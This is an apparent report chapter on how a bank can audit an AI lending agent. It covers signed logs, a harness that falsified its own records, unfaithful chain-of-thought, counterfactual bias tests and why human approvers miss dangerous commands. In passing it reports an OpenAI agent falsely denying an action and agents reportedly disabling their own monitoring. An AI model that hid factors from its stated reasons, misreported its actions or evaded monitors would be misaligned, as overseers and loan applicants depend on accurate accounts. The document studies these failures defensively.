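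Work on a shared standard has been slow. On 6 July 2026 the IETF declined a request, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), for a meeting to set up a working group on the subject. A month earlier it had published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) as a proposed standard, but this is a general design for logs of signed statements and does not define a format for agents. The bank's contract should therefore specify properties, such as nightly deposits with a named outsider, instead of requiring compliance with a draft that may lapse in February 2027.

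### Finding missing entries

The simplest check for omissions is to number the entries. If a log goes from 41 to 43, entry 42 was removed or never saved. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that expired in October, would have an independent custodian check that the sequence is complete before accepting each record. It lists credit decisions among the actions to record. But numbering only reveals missing entries that had been given a number. If the agent's software acts without creating an entry, the next entry gets the next number and the log shows no gap.

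Zhao proves that no analysis of the log alone can establish that an agent kept to the rules. Over a month, an agent might do only what its log shows, or it might also make a forbidden payment and not log it. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same valid signatures and unbroken chain, so analysing it couldn't distinguish them.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a coding agent. The researchers added a hash chain to the agent's harness and made the harness falsify its own record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They also kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and comparing it with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

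In a later test on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. Careful reading was less reliable in a related test, where people noticed 37% of altered records. The AI model that noticed the most caught 85%, but it also wrongly suspected 42% of the unaltered ones. The ledger also revealed an unplanned fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, which had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

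These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to loans. The underlying gap probably exists there too, because Dai and colleagues found that the harness alone wrote the record in all 16 agent frameworks they examined.

A bank has an advantage because it already runs other systems with their own records. It can check that every payout in the payment system has a matching approval in the agent's log, and vice versa. A payout without an approval means that the log is incomplete or that someone bypassed the agent. If an approval has no payout, there may be an innocent reason, such as the customer changing her mind, or the entry may have been invented.

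The bank can't use payments to check that every refusal was logged, because refusals produce no payment. Instead, it should compare the agent's log with the applications received through the website. Suppose the website received 4,170 applications in March, and the log has decisions on 4,080 and lists 82 as open. Eight applications are missing from the log, and the bank can search for letters to those applicants in the system that sends its mail.

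Even a clear discrepancy may not show who was responsible. In a hypothetical teaching example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the entry may have disappeared from the log, or a person may have used the account. The bank can rule out the last possibility by giving the agent accounts that no employee can use. It should also have different teams run the agent and the systems it checks the log against, because an administrator with access to both could remove a payment from each.

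### What secure hardware can attest

The log may record that version 4.2 of the agent made a decision, but the vendor's software writes that entry too. Some processors can provide independent evidence through a process called remote attestation. As the software loads, the processor hashes it, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The bank compares this hash with the one for the version it tested. If they match and the chip is sound, the server loaded that version.

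*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes attaching remote attestation evidence to an agent's records to show what was running and in what configuration. Remote attestation is a well-established technique. Processors that support it are on sale, and large cloud companies rent them out, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them. Its use in agent records is much less mature. The IETF has a general architecture for remote attestation, but the rules for applying it to agent records are only a proposed work item in the draft.

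If a bank's vendor rents the model from its developer, the vendor's server can attest only to the harness it runs. The model runs on the developer's machines, which would need to provide their own attestation. Until they do, the bank has to rely on the developer's word, passed on by the vendor, about which model answered. The processor also needs to hash the prompts and lending policies, or somebody could change them without changing the hash.

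### True inputs and right decisions

All these methods can show what the agent received and did without showing that the information was correct. In another of Dai and colleagues' tests, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw it. The ledger of the model's traffic accurately recorded the false result. A separate record of the programs that had run exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the software test had failed, but only because that record contained the real outcome.

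No system inside the bank showed that the nurse had paid her debt. The record of the decision to refuse her could have had valid signatures, an unbroken chain, no missing entries and proof of exactly which model was used, and the decision would still have been based on a debt she no longer owed.

Emirdag's draft also states that its evidence does not show that an action was correct or legal. If the nurse had really owed the €3,000, a perfect record would have shown that the agent applied version 12 of the lending policy, but not whether it was right to refuse people like her. To judge that, the bank would need to know how often borrowers with similar debts repay and whether the rule treats them fairly.

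## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain its decision

The record of a refusal usually includes the reasons the agent gave. Even if nobody has altered the record, those reasons may not describe what led to the refusal.

Suppose a shop assistant applies for a €7,000 loan, and her debt repayments would take up 36% of her verified income. The bank's policy allows refusal above 35%, but also allows approval up to 40% if the rest of the application is strong. The agent proposes a refusal and writes that her income leaves too little margin. An analyst then runs the application 20 more times unchanged and 20 times with an address in a richer postcode. The agent proposes a refusal in 18 of the unchanged runs and 3 of the runs with the richer postcode.

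| Kind of account | What it has to do | The shop assistant's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | Sound like a sensible reason for the decision | It succeeds, because low income is a common reason to refuse a loan |
| Faithful explanation | Name what actually drove the decision | It fails, because it leaves out the postcode |
| Justification | Show that the decision was permissible | The policy allows a refusal at 36%, but the bank would struggle to defend approving the same finances in a richer district |

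A clerk can judge whether a reason is plausible by reading it, and whether it justifies the decision by comparing it with the policy. Neither check shows whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent actually reached the decision. Faithfulness also matters legally, because applicants in the EU can ask what procedure the bank actually applied.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if and only if that factor changes the decision. By this definition, an agent can also fail by citing something that made no difference, such as a late phone bill. Income may still have played a part in the shop assistant's case. If the agent also approves her with the old postcode and another €300 a month, both factors mattered and the stated reason was true but incomplete. Incomplete reasons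 are harder to spot than invented ones because every fact in them is correct.

### Experiments with planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model can also write an explanation afterwards if asked. Both kinds of text may leave out much of the computation behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that asking for one may influence the decision. A bank that wants reasons from its agent should therefore ask for them the same way in tests as in live use.

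Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of method in an early study, in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically swayed models, whose written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

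In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so a buyer can't assume that a long explanation is faithful.

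Young then ran the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, which covered 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so a bank can't assume that a bigger model will give more faithful reasons.

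These percentages are less precise than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from loan applications, where nobody knows in advance which detail will affect the model's decision.

### What the buyer gets to read

A model may mention a factor in its reasoning and then omit it from the answer that the customer sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, using 10,506 cases in which the models had followed a misleading one:

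| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a trace of the hint in about a third of the cases. The share of cases where keywords appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. Keyword searches miss paraphrases and can count a word like "source" when it has nothing to do with the hint. Still, a bank that stores only the agent's final answer probably loses useful evidence.

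OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the full text (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). One likely motive is to stop competitors from using the full text to train their own models. There is also a safety argument for keeping it private. If customers read the full text, the developer would be under pressure to train the model to make it presentable, and the model might learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour without behaving any better. If the text stays private, the developer can avoid training the model to change it and can search it for those signs.

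A summary of the agent's reasoning might leave out the one sentence that mentions a postcode. The bank should ask the vendor whether the trace will contain the full reasoning, a summary or neither, and whether an investigator could see the full text after a complaint.

Agents can also give false accounts of what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is another reason to check an agent's account against records it doesn't write, such as a file server's log. But no log can show how much weight the model gave to a postcode, so the bank has to find that out by experiment.

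### Changing one input and running the case again

The analyst tested the shop assistant's postcode by changing only that input and running the case again. The bank could test the nurse's outdated credit file in the same way, without access to the inside of the model. This gives stronger evidence than the agent's stated reasons. If the decision changes more often than it does in unchanged reruns, the input matters, whatever the agent wrote.

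Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method with an AI investigator. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses because two parameter names, "max" and "min", misled it. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", which left the calculation unchanged, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

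The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone. If a vendor offers the bank a view of the model's internals, the bank should still run the changed cases.

An agent's opinion of what would have changed its decision also has to be tested. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that someone has to run the altered case in a new session, because the model's earlier decision can bias its response if it is still in the context.

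In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one characteristic, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing. They looked for characteristics that shifted the decisions but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by around two or three points, usually without saying so, and two favoured applications written in a formal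 tone. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and the applications were artificial, so the bank can't assume that its own agent has the same biases, but it can use the same test to check.

### Two hundred pairs

Suppose the bank takes 200 applications from a prosperous district and makes a copy of each with an address in a poorer one. It runs both versions:

| | Approved with new postcode | Refused with new postcode |
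|---|---|---|
| **Approved with original postcode** | 112 | 21 |
| **Refused with original postcode** | 5 | 62 |

The decision stayed the same in 174 pairs. In the other 26, the new postcode turned 21 approvals into refusals and 5 refusals into approvals. If the postcode made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, so the bank would expect around 13 of each. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, measures how far the result departs from an even split:

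(21 − 5)² / (21 + 5) = 256 / 26 ≈ 9.8

A statistic of 9.8 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. If the postcode had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand such tests.

The approval rate fell by 8 percentage points, from 66.5% to 58.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. If 5,000 similar people a year applied from the poorer district, they would receive about 400 fewer approvals because of their postcode. The bank should now read the agent's reasons for the 21 new refusals. If the agent cited income in 17 of them, existing debts in 4 and the postcode in none, anyone who relied on its stated reasons would have missed the problem.

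A bank that tests 20 characteristics should expect about one to give a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, and the postcode result is still significant. The bank could also miss a smaller effect. A true difference of 4 points might produce 17 changes in one direction and 9 in the other, for a *p*-value of about 0.12. Detecting a bias as small as the one in Claude Sonnet 4 would take many more than 200 pairs.

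### Rerunning the unchanged cases

An agent can decide the same application differently on different days, so the bank should also run the 200 originals a second time, unchanged. Suppose 4 approvals become refusals and 5 refusals become approvals. The postcode can't have caused these nine changes. Chance could therefore account for the five refusals that became approvals in the main test, and it probably accounts for a few of the 21 new refusals. The test shows that the postcode affects the group, but not which applicants it affected. To find that out, the bank has to run each person's application many times, as the analyst did for the shop assistant.

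Leaving out the unchanged reruns can also make a change seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the bank tests only applications the agent refused last month. Some of these were borderline cases that the agent might approve on another run. If it approves 14 of 200 with a new postcode, the postcode seems to matter, but if it also approves 12 in an unchanged rerun, the postcode probably makes little difference. The vendor may also have updated the model since last month. The bank should run the original and altered applications afresh on the same version of the agent and compare those results.

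*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' answers were less faithful to their written reasoning when the models were less certain of the answer. Mixed results from reruns suggest this kind of uncertainty, so if the agent approves an application in 11 of 20 runs, the bank should be especially wary of a confident explanation for the refusal it sent.

### Inputs that go together

A postcode is connected with a street, a phone number, a rent and often an employer. If the bank changes only the postcode, it creates an applicant whose street doesn't exist in her district. The agent might refuse her because the mismatch looks like fraud, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the agent is biased against the district. The bank should use a complete, real address instead.

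Giving the applicant an invented address can also change the results from the agent's tools. A credit agency may find no record of her there, and the agent may then refuse her for lack of a credit history. To isolate the model's own use of the postcode, the bank can give the agent the saved tool results from the original run, but it should check them for the old address.

Correlated inputs can also hide an effect. The agent may be able to infer the old district from the applicant's employer or the branch where she banks, so changing her address might not change the decision. The bank could change all these details together, but then it wouldn't know which mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues used an AI judge to look for edits that altered more than they should, and it removed 42% of the characteristics they had planned to test. Some odd combinations still got through.

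Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise tests that change one feature at a time because they miss how factors interact. They instead compared real records that differed in at most two features. A bank could look for pairs of real applicants who have nearly the same finances but live in different districts. These pairs would be realistic, but the applicants might differ in ways the bank didn't record. If the real pairs and the edited applications both suggest that the postcode affected the decision, the bank has much better evidence than either would provide alone.

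### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped a clerk notice a mistake. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

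| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Their figures support this only weakly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Each percentage also rests on only about a hundred judgements, so a difference of four or even seven points could be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides looks promising, but a bank should try it with its own clerks first.

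Participants said in 83% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after the first model had answered, while the full reasoning was the text the first model had actually produced on the way to its answer.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used tasks closer to lending. Their 320 participants used a person's characteristics to predict either whether that person earned above a threshold or whether they would pass a course as a student. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant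 effect on accuracy.

Explanations can help people judge an AI's answers on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were wrong 40% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5% and accepted more of its right answers. In a smaller experiment with visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

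The difference may be because readers can check a verbal argument against the question, while an explanation of a visual pattern is harder to verify. A loan refusal has elements of both. A clerk can check whether the applicant's repayments come to 36% of her income, but can't tell from the file whether her postcode changed the decision. Even on the logic questions, people given explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

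The wider evidence is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Interventions, including explanations, improved this in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Links to the underlying documents may help, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people inspect the linked evidence. The bank could show the relevant line of the credit file on the clerk's screen, beside the reason that relies on it.

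### Why the bank should keep the reasons anyway

A model's stated reasons often contain information about how it decides. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, covering subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Other AI models were given the original model's decision in the first case and predicted its decision in the second, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. This suggests that models' explanations draw on some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

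Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into predicting the wrong decision in the second case. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. In the second case, the researchers swapped the sexes, and GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Its explanation had sounded like a general principle, and only the second case showed that the model didn't follow it.

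In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped human participants, as well as the predicting models, anticipate what a model would do in altered cases, although the benefit to people depended on how the researchers altered the cases.

For the bank, reasons are useful first of all for debugging. If the agent writes that an applicant earns €1,900 a year, an engineer can see that it has mistaken a monthly figure for an annual one without searching the whole trace. She still needs to correct the figure and run the case again, because the agent might refuse the applicant even with the correct figure.

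Reasons also give applicants something to contest. Someone refused for low income, for example, can send the bank a missing payslip. But if the stated reason didn't drive the decision, acting on it can waste the applicant's time. A shop assistant told that her income is too low might take on extra shifts for six months, then be refused again because of her postcode.

An agent's decision can be right or wrong whether or not its stated reason is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers. For example, a bank's agent could faithfully report that it refused someone because of a debt that was actually his father's. The decision would be wrong, but the bank would know exactly what to correct.

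The bank should therefore store the agent's reasons under a label such as "reasons given by the agent", separate from causes it has confirmed by experiment. Before putting a reason in a refusal letter, the bank can test it by experiment too. If the letter to the shop assistant will give her income as the reason, rerunning her application with a higher income should change the result. The bank would need a separate test to find out whether her postcode affected the decision, since the agent never mentioned it.

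## How well human overseers catch an agent's errors

Many of the bank's safeguards rely on a clerk. The rule program sends her the cases it isn't allowed to settle, and a refused applicant can demand that a person review the decision. How much these safeguards protect applicants depends on how often the clerk notices the agent's errors.

### Five ways to oversee an agent

A person can step in before an agent acts, while it works, or after it has finished.

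| Form of oversight | When the person acts | In the loan department | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every step | A clerk allows each fetch, search and decision | The number of requests |
| Approving a plan | Once, before the work starts | A clerk reads how the agent intends to handle a complicated case | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | During the work | A clerk follows the agent on a dashboard and can stop it | Long stretches when nothing happens |
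| Responding to alerts | When software flags something | A clerk gets every proposed refusal | Nobody sees an error that triggers no alert |
| Reviewing afterwards | After the decision takes effect | An auditor reads a sample of last month's decisions | The harm may already have happened |

Products often combine several safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for using websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

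The overseer may also need to check the agent's actions as well as its final decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the work it delivers. A loan decision can be correct even though the agent opened another customer's credit file while making it.

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3 (August 2026), is part of the same CEN-CENELEC series as the draft on logging. It has three categories of measures: continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. It has no category for approval in advance, although it has separate requirements to prevent unreviewed results in remote biometric identification.

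The draft also sets requirements for four functions, which correspond to the powers in Article 14 of the AI Act. A clerk disregards a proposed refusal by deciding the case without it, and overrides it by replacing it with an approval. She reverses a refusal by withdrawing it after the letter has gone out. The fourth function brings the system to a safe state, so the bank could stop the agent without, for example, leaving a loan approved in one system and missing from another.

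Other clauses cover how quickly a person has to react, what happens when overseers have too much to do, and cases where nobody could intervene in time. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, so someone watching the screen probably couldn't have stopped it.

### Forty seconds a case

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Each of these is a matter of degree, and how much she needs depends on the job.

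In the earlier example, the bank's clerks receive about 67 proposed refusals every working day. If one loan officer has 45 minutes a day for all of them, each refusal gets about 40 seconds.

**Power to intervene.** The bank's overseer has a button that rejects the agent's proposal. Sterz and colleagues would call it a "pseudo-option" if the bank's software ignored it or the letter had already gone out. Even a working button can be unattractive to use. If she has to write a ten-minute report each time she rejects a proposal, each report takes up time in which she could review 15 other cases.

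An approver with 40 seconds to review a credit application can read the agent's reasons and compare the applicant's repayments with his income. She can't discover that a debt belongs to his father, or that the credit file is six weeks old, unless the screen shows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions while anticipating side effects, and that current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

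**Self-control** includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Sixty-seven similar refusals in a row could easily have the same effect.

**Fitting intentions.** The officer may want to protect applicants, but her manager counts how many cases she clears. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must hire the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. They add that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report afterwards and doubt they could justify their decision.

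The loan officer has a working button, but she doesn't understand enough to know when to press it, and she may lack the attention and incentives. On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so a bank that gives her 40 seconds can't fairly blame her for the errors she misses. Overseers may sense this. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome.

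### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before most commands. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. As evidence for the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

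An approval rate of 97% could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless. To see how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was safe because only the text had changed.

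The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If Anthropic had used both, it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using the classifier alone. An approver who clicks through everything adds very little, even as a backup to a classifier.

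The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who click fastest. Even early in a session, testers failed to block about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

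The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful when their own files are at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably have been harder to spot. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and wants people to leave it running longer.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

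### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them harmful

A reviewer that blocks everything will stop every harmful action, so the bank also needs to know how many harmless actions a reviewer blocks. The August test doesn't include this figure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. The system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

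Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average rate in the test | 3 | 17 | about 300 |
| Person, after 50 requests | 1 | 19 | about 300 |
| Classifier, August test | 18 | 2 | about 40 |
| Classifier, earlier version | 17 | 3 | about 40 |
| Earlier version, first stage only | 19 | 1 | about 850 |

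The table combines rates from different groups and versions, so it is only a rough estimate. It assumes that people reject 3% of harmless requests, because Claude Code users reject 3% of requests overall, and that the August classifier has the same false alarm rate as the earlier one. Some of the 300 rejections would also be reasonable, for example if the user had changed her mind.

The last row shows that catching more harmful actions also meant blocking more harmless ones. The earlier classifier had two stages: a quick filter, then a slower check of the actions it flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage removed nearly all of these false alarms but let through about two more harmful actions.

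With the August classifier, a person could review only the 58 or so actions it had blocked, about 18 of them harmful, and decide which to release. At ten minutes each, this would take less than ten hours. Reviewing all 10,000 actions for 40 seconds each would take 111 hours, and only one in 500 would be harmful. However, if the person reviewed only the blocked actions, nobody would be looking for the two harmful ones that the classifier missed.

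As the agent improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false. If only 2 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, there would still be about 40 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. Clerks might then start to dismiss the alarms too.

### What people do as they gain experience

In the usage study it published in February 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

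Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users were catching dangerous mistakes. Users interrupted most often to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Unlike a loan decision, software can be tested before release, which Anthropic says makes it unusually easy to supervise.

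The company therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it thinks would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its August test supports the point about safety.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone.

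The researchers think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not whether they missed more errors.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Repeated approval therefore does not always mean growing trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a similar gap between delegation and trust among 56 engineering students who judged an AI's answers about videos. The students became more willing to hand over a similar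 task as the session went on, even after the analysis controlled for their trust in the AI. In 58.7% of cases, they still said they would use the AI but check its output. Those answers describe intentions, however, and people may check very little in practice, as Anthropic's testers did.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can develop from behaviour that is reasonable at first. Suppose 199 of every 200 refusals the agent proposes are correct. A clerk who signs them all unread will sign a wrong one only about every three working days, and she may never hear about it. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational to attend to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

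Seeing the agent's answer first also affects how people read the evidence. A clerk who knows that the agent has recommended refusing an applicant is more likely to notice a missed payment than two pay rises.

Some errors also give no sign that anything is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

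The loan system accepts a wrongful refusal like any other and shows no error. The experiment also gives reason not to measure oversight by activity, because a clerk who opens every document and spends four minutes on each case may still be checking the wrong things.

Poorly designed requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request had been uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

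The bank can avoid the second problem by including the reason for a refusal in the request for approval. The loan officer would have had a good chance of helping the nurse if she had seen "Refuse because of a €3,000 debt, from a credit file 44 days old" instead of "Refuse application 48213?", which gives no reason. But the text should come from the bank's own records, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also warns of attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to deceive tired reviewers.

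### Whether professionals correct a biased AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight by people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate borrowing, they received money that grew threefold and chose how much to pay back.

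The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to recommend applicants. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" AI used both, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

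The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without an AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. Human oversight didn't prevent either bias, although the overseers knew about the risk.

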